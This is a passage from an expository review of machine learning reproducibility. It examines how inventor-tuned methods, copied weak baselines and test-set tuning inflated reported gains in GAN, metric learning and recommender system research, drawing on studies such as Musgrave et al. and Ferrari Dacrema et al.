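Lucic and colleagues also measured FID against the test images every few passes through the data, kept the best value from each run, and used those values to choose the settings. The final scores come from the same test images, so they are somewhat too good. This probably affects the comparison only slightly, because all seven variants got the same treatment and FID varies little between samples of 10,000 images.

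They also did not compare their scores with those the inventors had published. Their results show how much tuning can change a comparison of GANs, but not how much of any particular published gain was due to inventor advantage.

### Later comparisons of GANs

Lucic and colleagues had warned that larger networks and more detailed pictures might separate the methods more clearly. Four of the five researchers and a new colleague followed this up in *A Large-Scale Study on Regularization and Normalization in GANs* (Kurach, Lucic and colleagues, 2019), using deeper networks on larger pictures of faces and bedrooms. They tried 24 combinations of settings from published papers and then searched automatically for better ones.

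Spectral normalization, which other researchers had introduced the year before, gave the clearest gain and improved the images consistently. It divides each matrix of the discriminator's parameters by the largest factor by which that matrix can stretch an input, which stops the discriminator from reacting too sharply to small changes. In one comparison, the non-saturating loss needed at least six tries with a gradient penalty to get below an FID of 100, while two tries with spectral normalization gave a better score. Kurach and colleagues also reproduced the inventors' own results on CIFAR-10. The inventors' claim therefore held up when others tested it, and giving every method the same search did not remove every difference between them.

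They found the non-saturating loss stable enough to recommend as the default, together with spectral normalization. *How does Lipschitz Regularization Influence GAN Training?* (2018) is consistent with this. Its sample images from a WGAN with spectral normalization are similar in quality to others made with deliberately degenerate loss functions. The exact formula for the loss seems to matter much less once the discriminator is constrained.

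Kurach and colleagues also summarized the 2017 study as having found "no statistically significant difference" between the newer models and the non-saturating GAN. The CelebA column contradicts this. The study's own wording, that no variant won consistently, already made the old method look better than the results did, and the later summary makes it look better still.

They also found that scores copied from one paper into another can be misleading, because researchers compute FID differently. Some compare against the training images and others against the test images, and the number of images varies. These choices alone can shift the score by more than 10%.

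The largest set of reruns shows the effect of such differences. *StudioGAN* (Kang, Shin and Park, 2022) reimplemented 30 GANs in one codebase and trained them under one protocol. The published FIDs on CIFAR-10 were 14.73 for BigGAN and 6.96 for the newer StyleGAN2, a lead of 7.8 points. In the new code they scored 4.16 and 3.69, a lead of about half a point. Another paper had reported 7.27 for BigGAN, so the three teams' scores for methods called BigGAN ranged from 4.16 to 14.73.

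The search was not equal, because Kang and colleagues did not give each method a fixed number of tries. They credit their better scores partly to careful choice of hyperparameters. Some of their versions did much worse than the published ones. PD-GAN's score worsened from 17.5 to 29.8 on CIFAR-10, and SAGAN's from 18.3 to 51.8 on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. They could not find the causes, so these results are weak evidence of whether the original claims were sound. Kang and Park had also helped to invent ReACGAN, which finished ahead of BigGAN in the main ImageNet comparison.

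Even so, the reruns clearly show that GANs improved. On CIFAR-10, scores fell from 48.3 for the early design DCGAN to 2.3 for a version of StyleGAN2 with data augmentation (random alterations to the images during training). Most of that progress came from bigger and better networks, normalization and augmentation, several of which Lucic and colleagues had deliberately held fixed. Their result applies to the choice of loss on a modest network, not to GAN research as a whole.

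### Metric learning and its two classic losses

Metric learning trains a network to turn each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that images of the same kind get similar lists. If each list is plotted as a point in space, photographs of one bird species should form a tight cluster, well away from other species. The method suits tasks such as image search and face recognition, where the program must handle products or people that were not in its training data.

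The contrastive loss, from 2006, works on pairs of images:

contrastive loss = [dₚ − m_pos]₊ + [m_neg − dₙ]₊

dₚ is the distance between two images of the same kind, and dₙ is the distance between two images of different kinds. The brackets with a plus sign mean negative values count as zero. The loss is zero when matching images are closer than m_pos and non-matching ones are further apart than m_neg. Many programs set m_pos to zero, so training always pulls matching images together.

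The triplet loss, also from 2006, compares distances with each other. It takes an image (the anchor), another of the same kind and one of a different kind:

triplet loss = [d_ap − d_an + m]₊

The distance from the anchor to the matching image is d_ap, the distance to the non-matching image is d_an, and m is a margin. If the distances are 0.5 and 0.9, the matching image is already closer to the anchor. With a margin of 0.1, the loss is zero, so this triplet has no effect on training. With a margin of 1, the loss is 0.6, and training keeps widening the gap between the two distances when it could focus on harder triplets.

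The usual score is Precision@1, which most papers in the field call Recall@1. For each test image, the program finds the nearest other test image, and the score is the percentage of cases in which the two are of the same kind.

From 2016 to 2019, researchers published a long series of new losses for metric learning. Many of their papers reported scores more than double those of the contrastive loss and nearly 50% higher than those of the triplet loss.

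### Thirteen losses retested

In *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) retested 13 losses and one combination of a loss with a "miner", a procedure that picks out informative pairs of images. Every method used the same network, already trained on ImageNet, and the same optimizer, batch size and way of cropping the images. They used three standard data sets: CUB200 (11,788 photographs of 200 bird species), Cars196 (16,185 photographs of 196 car models) and Stanford Online Products, or SOP (120,053 photographs of 22,634 products).

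They tuned each loss with 50 rounds of Bayesian search, which learns from earlier tries, as the language model tuner did. Each round used four-fold cross-validation. They divided the training half of the categories into four parts, trained on three, measured accuracy on the fourth, and repeated this until each part had served once as the validation set. The other half was the test set and was not used in the search. Both the search and the final test therefore evaluated each loss on bird species absent from training.

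For each loss, they did 10 training runs with the best settings and averaged the results. Each run produced four networks, one for each rotation. The table gives Precision@1 for the two classic losses and some of the newer ones, with the four networks' embeddings joined into one.

| Loss | Year | CUB200 | Cars196 | SOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No metric learning | – | 51.1 | 46.9 | 50.7 |
| Contrastive | 2006 | 68.1 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
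| Triplet | 2006 | 64.2 | 79.1 | 72.7 |
| ProxyNCA | 2017 | 65.7 | 83.6 | 75.9 |
| Margin | 2017 | 63.6 | 81.2 | 71.0 |
| CosFace | 2018 | 67.3 | 85.5 | 75.8 |
| ArcFace | 2019 | 67.5 | 85.4 | 76.2 |
| FastAP | 2019 | 63.2 | 78.5 | 72.6 |
| Multi-similarity with miner | 2019 | 67.7 | 83.7 | 75.1 |
| SoftTriple | 2019 | 67.3 | 84.5 | 76.1 |

On CUB200 the contrastive loss has the highest average, but its 0.4-point lead over the runner-up is within the margin of error. Thirteen years of new losses had brought no improvement on this benchmark. On the other two data sets, the best newer losses beat the contrastive loss by 3.7 points (Cars196) and 3.1 points (SOP), and each score has a 95% confidence interval of less than half a point. These are relative gains of 4% to 5%, whereas papers had claimed more than 100%.

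Musgrave and colleagues described the trend over the years as a relatively flat line and the real improvements as "marginal at best". That is fair for the bird dataset but too harsh for the cars, where going from 81.8% to 85.5% removes a fifth of the errors. On SOP, the five losses that work by classification (comparing each image with a learned representative of each category instead of with other images) all scored between 75.7 and 76.2, while no loss based on pairs or triplets scored above 75.1. This looks like real progress for classification losses as a group, although their scores barely differ from one another.

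CosFace, the best loss on Cars196, and ArcFace, the best on SOP, both came from face recognition research. Their formulas are not specific to faces, yet metric learning papers had consistently left such losses out of their comparisons. Inventors of new losses had therefore been claiming first place in tables that omitted some of the strongest competitors.

### How a weak baseline spread

The published gains were so large because the two classic losses had such low published scores. Musgrave and colleagues think that some of these scores go back to Song, Xiang and colleagues (2015). Their paper, *Deep Metric Learning via Lifted Structured Feature Embedding* (presented at a conference in 2016), introduced a new loss and used the two old ones as baselines.

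Song and colleagues divided each batch of 128 images into 64 separate pairs for the contrastive loss, although 128 images contain 8,128 possible pairs. For the triplet loss, they divided 120 images into 40 triplets. Their own loss used every pair in the batch. They were open about this difference, since separate pairs were the existing practice and using the full batch was their paper's main idea. But the comparison combined two changes, a new formula and a much better use of the data, and the old formulas could also have used the full batch.

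They also set the margin to 1 for all methods. Musgrave and colleagues found that the best margin for the triplet loss is usually around 0.1, but all embeddings in their set-up have the same length, and a suitable margin depends on the scale of the distances. Still, nobody appears to have tuned the old loss before recording its score.

Later researchers copied the scores. *Hard-Aware Deeply Cascaded Embedding* (Yuan, Yang and Zhang, 2016) listed the contrastive loss at 26.4 on CUB200, 21.7 on Cars196 and 42.0 on SOP. Its own method, HDC, applies the contrastive loss at three depths of one network and gives the harder pairs to the deeper parts. HDC scored 73.7 on Cars196, more than three times the copied 21.7.

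The same paper contains what a reader needs to take that gain apart, because Yuan and colleagues also ran baselines of their own.

| Baseline on Cars196 | Baseline score | HDC score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive loss, copied score | 21.7 | 73.7 | 52.0 |
| Contrastive loss, every pair in the batch | 56.0 | 73.7 | 17.7 |
| The same, trained on the hardest half of the pairs | 67.6 | 73.7 | 6.1 |
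| The same, against the part of HDC with an equally long embedding | 67.6 | 71.4 | 3.8 |

The last row is the fairest comparison, because the full HDC embedding has 384 numbers and the baseline's has 128, and longer embeddings tend to score higher. About 48 of the 52 points came from better use of the batch, harder pairs and a longer embedding. Yuan and colleagues deserve credit for reporting the stronger baselines, but their table comparing HDC with other published methods uses the copied ones.

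The paper's score of 40.5 on Cars196 for the starting network, with no metric learning, should also have raised suspicion. If the copied 21.7 were right, training with the contrastive loss would have cut the network's accuracy by nearly half. Embedding length could explain part of the difference, since the starting network's embedding had 1,024 numbers, but hardly all of it.

Some inventors did build a strong baseline, and their gains were small. Many tables list the triplet loss at 36.1 on CUB200. *Deep Metric Learning with Hierarchical Triplet Loss* (2018) reran it instead of copying that score and got 55.9, better than the best result then published. The paper's new method reached 57.1, a gain of 1.2 points. Compared with the copied score, the gain would have been 21 points.

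*SoftTriple Loss* (2019) did the same with a classification loss, normalized softmax. It reported a lead of more than 3 points over the previous best published result on SOP, but only 0.4 points over its own softmax baseline, measured with short embeddings. When Musgrave and colleagues retested both losses on SOP, SoftTriple led by 0.45 points, almost the same as its reported gain over the carefully run baseline. Similarly, the reported gain for the SOAP optimizer, whose inventors had tuned AdamW separately, came closest to the retested figure.

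*Deep Metric Learning using Similarities from Nonlinear Rank Approximations* (2019) had already complained that papers using the standard benchmarks published "incomparable results", and it reran the main losses on one network for that reason. Yet *Contrastive Bayesian Analysis for Deep Metric Learning* (October 2022) still listed the copied scores for the contrastive loss, 26.4 on CUB200 and 21.7 on Cars196. Musgrave and colleagues had explained two years earlier where those scores probably came from.

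### Better networks and choices made on the test set

Differences between networks, as well as weak baselines, inflated reported gains. Musgrave and colleagues point to a widely cited 2017 paper that claimed a large improvement for a method running on the ResNet50 network, while the methods it was compared with ran on the older GoogLeNet. Before any metric learning, ResNet50 scores 48.7 on CUB200 and GoogLeNet 41.1. On Cars196, ResNet50 leads by 9.6 points. Much of the improvement therefore probably came from the network.

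Smaller differences were harder to spot. Several papers described a simple way of cropping the training images, but their released code used a more elaborate one that helps prevent overfitting. The code for a 2019 paper froze some of the network's parameters during training, which the paper did not mention. According to a comment in the code, this added 2 points on CUB200.

The most common fault was choosing settings on the test set. Most papers divided the categories into a training half and a test half, with no validation set. During training, researchers measured accuracy on the test half at regular intervals and reported the highest value. They also used test accuracy to tune hyperparameters.

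This inflates a score in two ways. First, the highest of many checks is partly luck. If the true accuracy stays at 60% over 20 checks and each check is typically off by half a point, independently of the others, the highest will average about 60.9%. Second, repeated tuning finds settings that suit these particular test categories and might not suit others. Even a small inflation matters because many papers in the field claimed improvements of only a few points, without confidence intervals.

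Lucic and colleagues made the same mistake with GANs, but they made it equally for all seven variants. In a paper that introduces a new loss, the inventors typically tune only their own method on the test set and copy the scores of the others. The new method alone then gets the benefit of any settings that happen to suit the test categories. (If the copied scores also came from tuning on the test set, the bias is smaller.)

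### Objections, and a second retest

Musgrave and colleagues searched for the best hyperparameters of each loss but fixed most of the other training settings. For every loss, they used batches of 32 images and a learning rate of 0.000001 for all parameters except those belonging to the loss itself. Lucic and colleagues, by contrast, had searched over the learning rate for every GAN. The comparisons of optimizers showed that using the same setting for every method can put one of them at a disadvantage.

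Small batches put at least one loss, FastAP, at a disadvantage. FastAP tries to improve the ranking of all images in a batch by their distance from a given one, so a small batch gives it few images to rank. It came last on CUB200 and Cars196. When Musgrave and colleagues repeated the CUB200 test with batches of 256, FastAP improved markedly and matched the others. The other results hardly changed, which suggests that batch size does not explain the general pattern. They did not repeat the test on the other two data sets, and they left FastAP out when they calculated the average retested gain.

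A better check is a comparison by a second team with different fixed settings. Roth, Milbich and colleagues (2020) published one at about the same time, *Revisiting Training Strategies and Generalization Performance in Deep Metric Learning*. They compared 14 losses, some with several ways of choosing triplets, using the network ResNet50, the optimizer Adam and a learning rate ten times as high. Their search was much smaller, covering a few values around those that each loss's inventors had proposed, and they averaged five runs. They were also less neutral, since their paper proposes an addition to existing losses.

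They too found the losses much closer in performance than the literature indicated. On CUB200, the contrastive loss scored 61.5 and the margin loss, one of their two best overall, scored 63.1. The gap was wider on SOP, where the contrastive loss scored 73.2 and the margin loss 78.4. Both teams found that some newer losses kept a lead of several points on SOP.

The two studies differed on which losses those were. The margin loss, which did so well for Roth and colleagues, came last on SOP in the other study, 2 points behind the contrastive loss. The network, optimizer, batches and search all differed between the studies, so the cause is unknown. A loss's rank in either table may not carry over to a new project, so it is probably worth trying several.

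Roth and colleagues also tested the triplet loss with four ways of choosing the triplets. On SOP, it scored 67.9 with random triplets and 77.4 with triplets selected to cover a wide range of distances. The margin loss scored 78.4 with the same distance-based selection. An inventor of the margin loss could therefore have reported a gain of 10.5 points over the triplet loss with random triplets, or 1 point over the triplet loss with distance-based selection.

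## Recommender systems: authors' own code against tuned simple methods

Musgrave and colleagues used fixed settings for every metric learning loss, which put at least one loss, FastAP, at a disadvantage. Researchers who study recommender systems, programs that suggest films, products or articles to users, avoided this problem by running each new method with its inventors' own code, data and settings. They also ran older, simpler methods that they had tuned carefully. In most cases, at least one of the older methods did better than the new one.

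### How a recommender ranks items

In top-n recommendation, a program starts with a table that has a row for each user, a column for each item, and a 1 wherever the user has bought, watched or clicked on the item. For each user, it ranks the remaining items and shows the first n. To test the program, researchers hide some of each user's choices and check how high it ranks them. If they hide one item per user, the hit rate at 10 (HR@10) is the share of users whose hidden item appears in the first ten. NDCG@10 also accounts for position. Each user's score is 1/log₂(r + 1) if the hidden item is in position r, or zero if it ranks below tenth, and researchers report the average over all users. First place scores 1, third place 0.5 and tenth place 0.29.

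Nearest-neighbour methods date from the 1990s and recommend items similar to those the user has already chosen. A common measure of the similarity between items i and j is

s_ij = (r_i · r_j) / (‖r_i‖ ‖r_j‖ + h)

where r_i is item i's column in the table. The top of the fraction counts the users who chose both items, and ‖r_i‖ is the square root of the number who chose item i. The shrink term h reduces similarities that rest on very few users. Suppose one person watched films A and B, and nobody else watched either. With h = 0 their similarity is 1, the maximum. With h = 10 it falls to 0.09. Two films with 100 viewers each, 80 of them in common, only go from 0.80 to 0.73. The program scores a candidate by adding up its similarities to the user's past choices, counting only the k nearest neighbours. Both h and k need tuning.

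RP³β, a graph method, measures the similarity between two items by a random walk. It calculates the chance of stepping from the first item to a user who chose it and then to the second item, and divides that chance by the second item's popularity raised to the power β.

Matrix factorization learns a short list of numbers for each user (p) and each item (q). It predicts how well a user and an item match by taking the dot product of their lists, p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … + p_d q_d. It became the standard method during the Netflix Prize, a contest that ran from 2006 to 2009. *Neural Collaborative Filtering* (He, Liao and colleagues, 2017) argued that the dot product was too simple and replaced it with a neural network. By then neural methods were taking over the field, although the survey *Deep Learning based Recommender System* (2017) said that most papers' choice of baselines and data sets seemed arbitrary.

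### Eighteen papers, seven of them repeatable

Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, searched the proceedings of four leading conferences from 2015 to 2018 and found 18 papers that proposed neural methods for top-n recommendation. They could repeat the experiments in only seven. For the other 11, they could not get working code or usable data, even after writing to the inventors and waiting 30 days.

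The retests of GANs and metric learning losses ran every method on the same data under the same conditions. A method can do badly in such a test because the data do not suit it or because the re-testers made a mistake in rewriting it. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues instead kept each paper's data, metrics and core code, and evaluated their own baselines the same way. They changed a paper's procedure only where they found a fault, such as a non-standard formula for NDCG. This design tests each paper's claims in the setup its inventors chose, but it cannot rank the seven neural methods against one another, since each ran under different conditions.

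Six of the seven new methods often lost to a nearest-neighbour or graph method. The seventh, Mult-VAE, beat the best of these simple methods by 10% to 20%. It also beat SLIM, a linear model from 2011, by up to 5% on the measures used in the Mult-VAE paper. But on the Netflix data, its NDCG@100 was 0.376 against SLIM's 0.375, so its advantage there depended on the choice of measure.

### Collaborative Memory Networks

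Collaborative Memory Networks (CMN), from 2018, combine matrix factorization and neighbourhoods in a neural network. The inventors reported that CMN beat every baseline on all three data sets: CiteULike-a (scientific articles), Pinterest (images) and Epinions (product reviews). They included a nearest-neighbour method, but without the shrink term, and did not say how they tuned the baselines. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues reproduced CMN's results and added their own baselines.

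| Method | CiteULike-a, HR@10 | CiteULike-a, NDCG@10 | Pinterest, NDCG@10 | Epinions, NDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular items | 0.278 | 0.154 | 0.141 | 0.455 |
| Nearest neighbours (items) | 0.888 | 0.719 | 0.554 | 0.334 |
| RP³β | 0.894 | 0.735 | 0.557 | 0.310 |
| CMN | 0.891 | 0.694 | 0.543 | 0.359 |

On CiteULike-a, CMN puts the hidden article in the top ten about as often as RP³β but tends to rank it lower. All four personalised baselines in the study beat CMN on NDCG@10, so its loss doesn't depend on one baseline out of many scoring well by chance. On Pinterest the differences are small.

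On Epinions, CMN clearly beats the personalised baselines, so its inventors could fairly have reported a gain. But they did not compare it with showing everyone the same list of the most popular items, which works much better than CMN or any of the baselines. A few items account for an unusually large share of the choices in this data set, and CMN recommends items that are 8% to 25% more popular than those the baselines recommend. Its advantage over them may therefore come from favouring popular items.

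Another of the seven methods, SpectralCF, owed its best result to a faulty division of the data. Its inventors had published the training and test sets for one collection of film ratings, and on these it found 50% more of the hidden items than the best baseline. But popular films made up far more of the test set than they would in a random division. When the re-testers divided the data at random, as the paper described, and retuned SpectralCF, it did slightly worse than the popularity list. They asked the inventors about the discrepancy and got no explanation.

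### The extended study

*A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2021) is a longer study covering six conferences. The team could repeat the experiments in 12 of the 26 relevant papers. Nearest-neighbour and graph methods outperformed eight of the 12 neural methods, and adding stronger baselines, including matrix factorization and linear models, raised the number to 11. Only Mult-VAE was clearly better than all the older methods, and on only one of the two data sets where the team could reproduce its results.

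Three of the 11 neural methods counted as outperformed still won on one very sparse data set, where the program has few choices per user to learn from. Some baselines were also newer than the methods they beat. A 2015 paper could not have included EASEᴿ, a linear model from 2019. But older baselines were often enough. A matrix factorization method from 2008 beat Collaborative Deep Learning, from 2015, at every list length on one version of the CiteULike-a data set.

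The released code showed another source of inflated scores. In seven of the 12 cases, the inventors had used the test set to decide how long to train, or had reported the best test score from any point in training, as many metric learning researchers did. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues instead used a validation set to decide how long to train.

Some neural methods improved on earlier neural methods but still did worse than simple ones. The Collaborative Variational Autoencoder (2017) beat Collaborative Deep Learning, as its inventors reported. With lists of 50 articles on CiteULike-a, it found 8% of the hidden articles and Collaborative Deep Learning found 6%, but a tuned nearest-neighbour method that also used the articles' content found 19%.

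### When re-testers tune only the baselines

Both studies tuned the baselines but mostly did not retune the neural methods. In 2019, the team tried 35 settings of each baseline on each data set. They retuned only one neural method, SpectralCF, and ran the others with their inventors' published settings. They considered this appropriate because the inventors had chosen those settings for the same data and evaluation, and they left further retuning to future work. The extended study tried 50 settings of each baseline and again retuned only SpectralCF. Yet it also advises researchers to tune every method for each data set, and calls a comparison of tuned and untuned methods meaningless.

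Computing time was probably a major reason for the choice. One neural method, Deep Matrix Factorization, took almost five days to train on a single data set. Fifty trials would have taken about 250 days, almost as long as the whole extended study, which took 253.

*A Worrying Reproducibility Study of Intent-Aware Recommendation Models* (Shehzad, Ferrari Dacrema and Jannach, 2025) later showed how much retuning can matter. It examined neural methods that try to infer what a user is currently looking for. The inventors of one such method, DGCF, had released a single group of settings. With these, DGCF found 13.3% of the hidden items in its top 20 on a data set of visited places, against 18.3% for the simpler method RP³β. With settings from another team's systematic search, DGCF found 17.3%, close to the 17.9% in its inventors' paper. Retuning therefore cut its deficit relative to RP³β from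 27% to 5%. On the other two data sets, retuning also narrowed the gap but did not close it, and on one of them DGCF stayed far behind.

The inventors' published scores are therefore an important safeguard against unfair reruns. If a rerun matches the published score, the re-testers got the method to perform as well as its inventors did, and the inventors had every reason to tune it well. The extended study could not match the published results for some of the 12 methods, so the safeguard is weaker for those.

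A new search could still find better settings than the inventors did. That could easily reverse a small gap, such as the 0.003 difference in hit rate between CMN and RP³β, but probably not the gap between 8% and 19% in the CiteULike-a comparison. Unequal tuning weakens any claim that the simple methods are inherently better, but the main criticism still holds because it concerns the gains that inventors reported with their own best settings.

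### Old methods beat years of new results

Rendle, Zhang and Koren (2019), in *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines*, avoided some of this problem by comparing their reruns of old methods with the new methods' published scores. They used MovieLens 10M, a benchmark of ten million film ratings, where the task is to predict the rating a user gives a film. Methods are scored by root mean square error, which measures the typical size of the mistake in stars, so lower is better.

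| Method | Error reported in papers on newer methods | Error when rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorization, trained by gradient descent | 0.826 and 0.803 | 0.772 |
| Bayesian matrix factorization | 0.8197 | 0.7633 |
| Best new method (MRMA, 2017) | 0.7634 | not rerun |

Bayesian matrix factorization averages over many plausible versions of the model instead of using one. It had ranked near the bottom in the published comparisons, but when rerun it matched the best result of five years of research. When the team also used the date of each rating, as Netflix Prize contestants had done a decade earlier, the error fell to 0.7587. Adding information about which users had rated which films lowered it to 0.7485. That last figure slightly understates the error, because the program was also given the films each user had rated in the test set, though not the ratings themselves.

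The published scores contained warning signs. Different teams running essentially the same method got errors of 0.826 and 0.803. Many papers gave standard deviations to show that their gains were statistically significant. In one, the standard deviation for Bayesian matrix factorization was 0.0004, but running the method badly had added about 0.056 to its error, 140 times as much. Repeating a badly configured run measures how much its results vary, but cannot show that the configuration is bad.

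For the gradient descent version, the re-testers needed to try only eight combinations of learning rate and regularisation, because they knew from experience which ranges had worked in the Netflix Prize. They also represented each user and each film with a much longer list of numbers, up to 512, which improved the results.

Rendle and Koren were not neutral, since Koren had invented several of the methods that did well in the Netflix Prize and Rendle had written the software for the reruns. But the new methods' inventors had also produced those methods' scores, so experts ran both sides of the comparison. Rendle and colleagues conceded that better tuning might improve the new methods too.

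Rendle, Zhang and Koren (2019) attributed the poor tuning of older methods to incentives. Netflix Prize contestants benefited from improving any method, old or new, and they repeatedly beat the published results for plain matrix factorization. On one part of the contest data, its error fell from 0.909 to 0.899, about as large an improvement as the leading team was making in a year. By contrast, a researcher who gets a better score from an old method on MovieLens, a standard research dataset, has little chance of publishing the result.

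### The dot product against the neural network

In *Neural Collaborative Filtering vs. Matrix Factorization Revisited*, Rendle, Krichene and colleagues (2020) retested the claim that a neural network should replace the dot product. They used the data and evaluation code from the 2017 paper and trained matrix factorization with the same loss. For each user, each method ranked the hidden item against 100 random others. Matrix factorization beat the published scores of NeuMF, the best of the neural versions, in every test but one. The published scores were probably too high, because the inventors had chosen when to stop training by looking at the test set.

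Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues had rerun NeuMF without this fault. Their NeuMF scored 0.435 in NDCG@10 on MovieLens and 0.558 on Pinterest, below the later matrix factorization scores of 0.452 and 0.579. They had also run a matrix factorization method themselves, trained by a different procedure, but it scored only 0.438 and 0.559. Re-testers who try to tune their baselines well can therefore still underestimate them.

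A neural network can in principle learn to compute a dot product, but Rendle and colleagues found this hard in tests with artificial data. With lists of 128 numbers, the network's error was more than 0.02 above that of a true dot product, even with 128,000 simulated users. On comparable real data, researchers consider a difference of 0.01 very large.

*Rethinking Neural vs. Matrix-Factorization Collaborative Filtering* (Xu, Ruan and colleagues, 2021), a theoretical response, found that sufficiently large versions of the two methods can represent similar patterns. Which method predicts better depends partly on whether it must handle cases outside its training data. This limits any general claim that the dot product is better, but it does not restore NeuMF's lead on the original benchmarks.

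### BERT4Rec and SASRec

Reproductions can also disagree. SASRec (2018) and BERT4Rec (2019) are Transformers that predict a user's next choice from the order of earlier ones. SASRec learns by predicting each item from those before it, while BERT4Rec learns by filling in hidden items from those on both sides. BERT4Rec's inventors reported that it beat SASRec on all four of their data sets, by 5% to 14% in NDCG@10.

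Petrov and Macdonald (2022), in *A Systematic Review and Replicability Study of BERT4Rec for Sequential Recommendation*, collected 134 comparisons of BERT4Rec and SASRec from 40 papers, including four comparisons by BERT4Rec's inventors. BERT4Rec won 64%, SASRec won 24%, and the rest were ties. Much of the disagreement probably came from undertraining. With its default settings, the inventors' released code trained for about 42 minutes on a set of a million film ratings and fell far short of the published NDCG@10. It needed 21 hours to match that score. Petrov and Macdonald's own, faster version matched the original hit rates on three of the four data sets, and they concluded that BERT4Rec was better than SASRec when fully trained.

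The inventors' claim for BERT4Rec looked weak here partly because other people ran the method badly, many of them while using it as a baseline for newer methods of their own. One such paper reported an NDCG@10 on the film ratings of 0.062 for BERT4Rec and 0.168 for its own method, DuoRec, a gain of 171%. Against a better-trained BERT4Rec, which scored 0.154, the gain would have been 9%.

Petrov and Macdonald took great care in training BERT4Rec but ran SASRec with fixed, commonly used settings. A year later, in *Turning Dross Into Gold Loss*, Klenitskiy and Vasilev (2023) pointed out that the two methods also used different losses. During training, SASRec compares each correct item with one randomly chosen wrong item, while BERT4Rec compares it with every item in the catalogue. Klenitskiy and Vasilev trained SASRec with BERT4Rec's loss.

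| NDCG@10 | SASRec, original loss | BERT4Rec | SASRec, BERT4Rec's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 1M | 0.134 | 0.154 | 0.182 |
| MovieLens 20M | 0.107 | 0.170 | 0.183 |
| Steam (games) | 0.051 | 0.066 | 0.064 |
| Beauty products | 0.013 | 0.019 | 0.033 |
| Yelp (businesses) | 0.012 | 0.022 | 0.025 |

The first two columns of scores support BERT4Rec's inventors, but the last suggests that they credited the wrong part of their method. The gain seems to come from the better loss function, and filling in hidden items may even be a disadvantage. This comparison also has weaknesses. Klenitskiy and Vasilev were promoting the modified SASRec, and BERT4Rec may still have been improving when training ended on MovieLens 1M, since it reached its best validation score in round 197 of a maximum of 200. Its final score was still close to the one Petrov and Macdonald had obtained.

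### Whether the field's practice has improved

The 2025 study of intent-aware methods found little change. Shehzad and colleagues selected 13 recent papers from highly ranked conferences and journals and could run the code from five, or 38%, compared with 39% in 2019. Each of the five methods did worse than at least one tuned traditional method. For two of the five, the inventors had fixed the learned vectors at 64 numbers for some or all baselines, in one case "for a fair comparison". As with optimizers, using the same settings for different methods does not mean they are equally well tuned. In one data set, test items had also leaked into the training data for 17,290 of 23,566 users.

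Five papers from one specialty cannot represent the whole field. Two of the three researchers who repeated the tests had worked on both earlier studies, and the team again tuned the baselines more than the neural methods.

Checks by other researchers have become more common. RecSys, the field's main conference, opened a special track for reproducibility in 2020 and at first barred authors from submitting repeats of their own work. Said and Bellogín (2026), in *Reproducibility in Recommender Systems*, counted two papers in the track's first year and 22 in 2025. They found that the track had improved transparency and documentation, but from 2023 the organisers also accepted new data sets, software and surveys, and repeats of earlier experiments became a minority. Even in this track, 29 of the 50 papers they analysed did not describe how the data had been divided, and some left out their tuning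 or relied on default settings. For 2026, the organisers restricted the track to reproductions and shared resources, and required reproductions to offer new findings beyond a rerun.

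## What published results show when papers are compared with one another

Repeating experiments can take months of computing. Researchers can also look for inventor advantage without training anything, by collecting results from published papers, which contain many thousands of comparisons and often include the same methods. These surveys cover far more methods than a retest can. But the researchers can't control how the original experiments were run, so two papers may disagree for reasons unrelated to who invented the methods.

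### The same two methods in different hands

Buchka and colleagues dealt with this problem best. They surveyed methods for preparing data on DNA methylation, a chemical marking of DNA. A widely used chip measures methylation at about 450,000 places in the genome. Researchers have to correct the chip's raw readings before analysing them, and they have proposed dozens of ways to do so. Because these methods clean data rather than learn a task, the survey's figures apply to machine learning only by analogy.

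Suppose a team introduces method B and compares it with an existing method, A. The team wants B to win. Later another team introduces method C and compares it with both A and B. That team wants C to win but has no stake in whether B beats A, so its comparison of A and B is neutral. A paper that introduces no method may also contain a neutral comparison. Buchka and colleagues examined 27 studies and found 19 pairs of methods that both the newer method's inventors and at least one neutral team had compared.

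If a field is making progress, newer methods should be better than older ones, so a high win rate for new methods does not prove bias. With the pairing, both kinds of paper compare the same two methods, so the methods' age and quality cannot explain a difference between the win rates.

| How the results are counted | Newer method wins in its inventors' papers | Newer method wins in neutral papers | Share of the excess over 50% that remains |
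|---|---|---|---|
| By paper | 94.7% (18 of 19) | 64.3% (49.5 of 77) | 32% |
| By separate test within papers | 83.2% (136.5 of 164) | 61.2% (408.5 of 667) | 34% |

A tie counts as half a win. The second row counts each test in a paper as a separate comparison, which brings the number of pairs to 28. Inventors win less often by this count because many of them report that their method loses some tests, even though they rank it first overall.

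If the newer methods were no better than the older ones, they would win half the time. They won 44.7 percentage points more often than that in their inventors' papers and 14.3 points more often in neutral papers, about a third as much. The newer methods were better on average, but by much less than their inventors' papers suggested.

The figure of one third is only a rough indication. Buchka and colleagues counted a narrow win the same as a large one, and measuring the size of the wins gives a different fraction. If the margins between methods follow a bell curve of equal width in both kinds of paper, the average margin fell to 23% of its original size by the figures in the first row and to 30% by those in the second. The researchers could not calculate confidence intervals, because the same methods and papers recur throughout the data. The person who recorded the results knew which papers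 came from inventors, expected them to be biased, and had to read some results off ambiguous graphs.

Neutral teams may also have run both methods carelessly, which would add noise, push the win rate towards 50% and make the newer methods look worse than they are. The win rate could also have fallen because inventors had neglected the older methods, chosen favourable data, or published only the methods that had done well by luck. A later experiment examined this question.

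### Research groups and software bugs

Shepperd, Bowes and Hall (2014), in *Researcher Bias*, asked how much published results depend on who did the work. They studied software defect prediction, in which a program learns to tell which parts of a piece of software contain bugs. They pooled 600 results from 42 studies that appeared between 2002 and 2010. The studies had used many different measures of success, so Shepperd and colleagues converted all of them to one, the Matthews correlation coefficient:

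MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of faulty parts the program flags, TN the number of sound parts it passes, FP the number of sound parts it flags, and FN the number of faulty parts it passes. A perfect program scores 1, and one that guesses scores about 0. The median score across the 600 results was 0.305.

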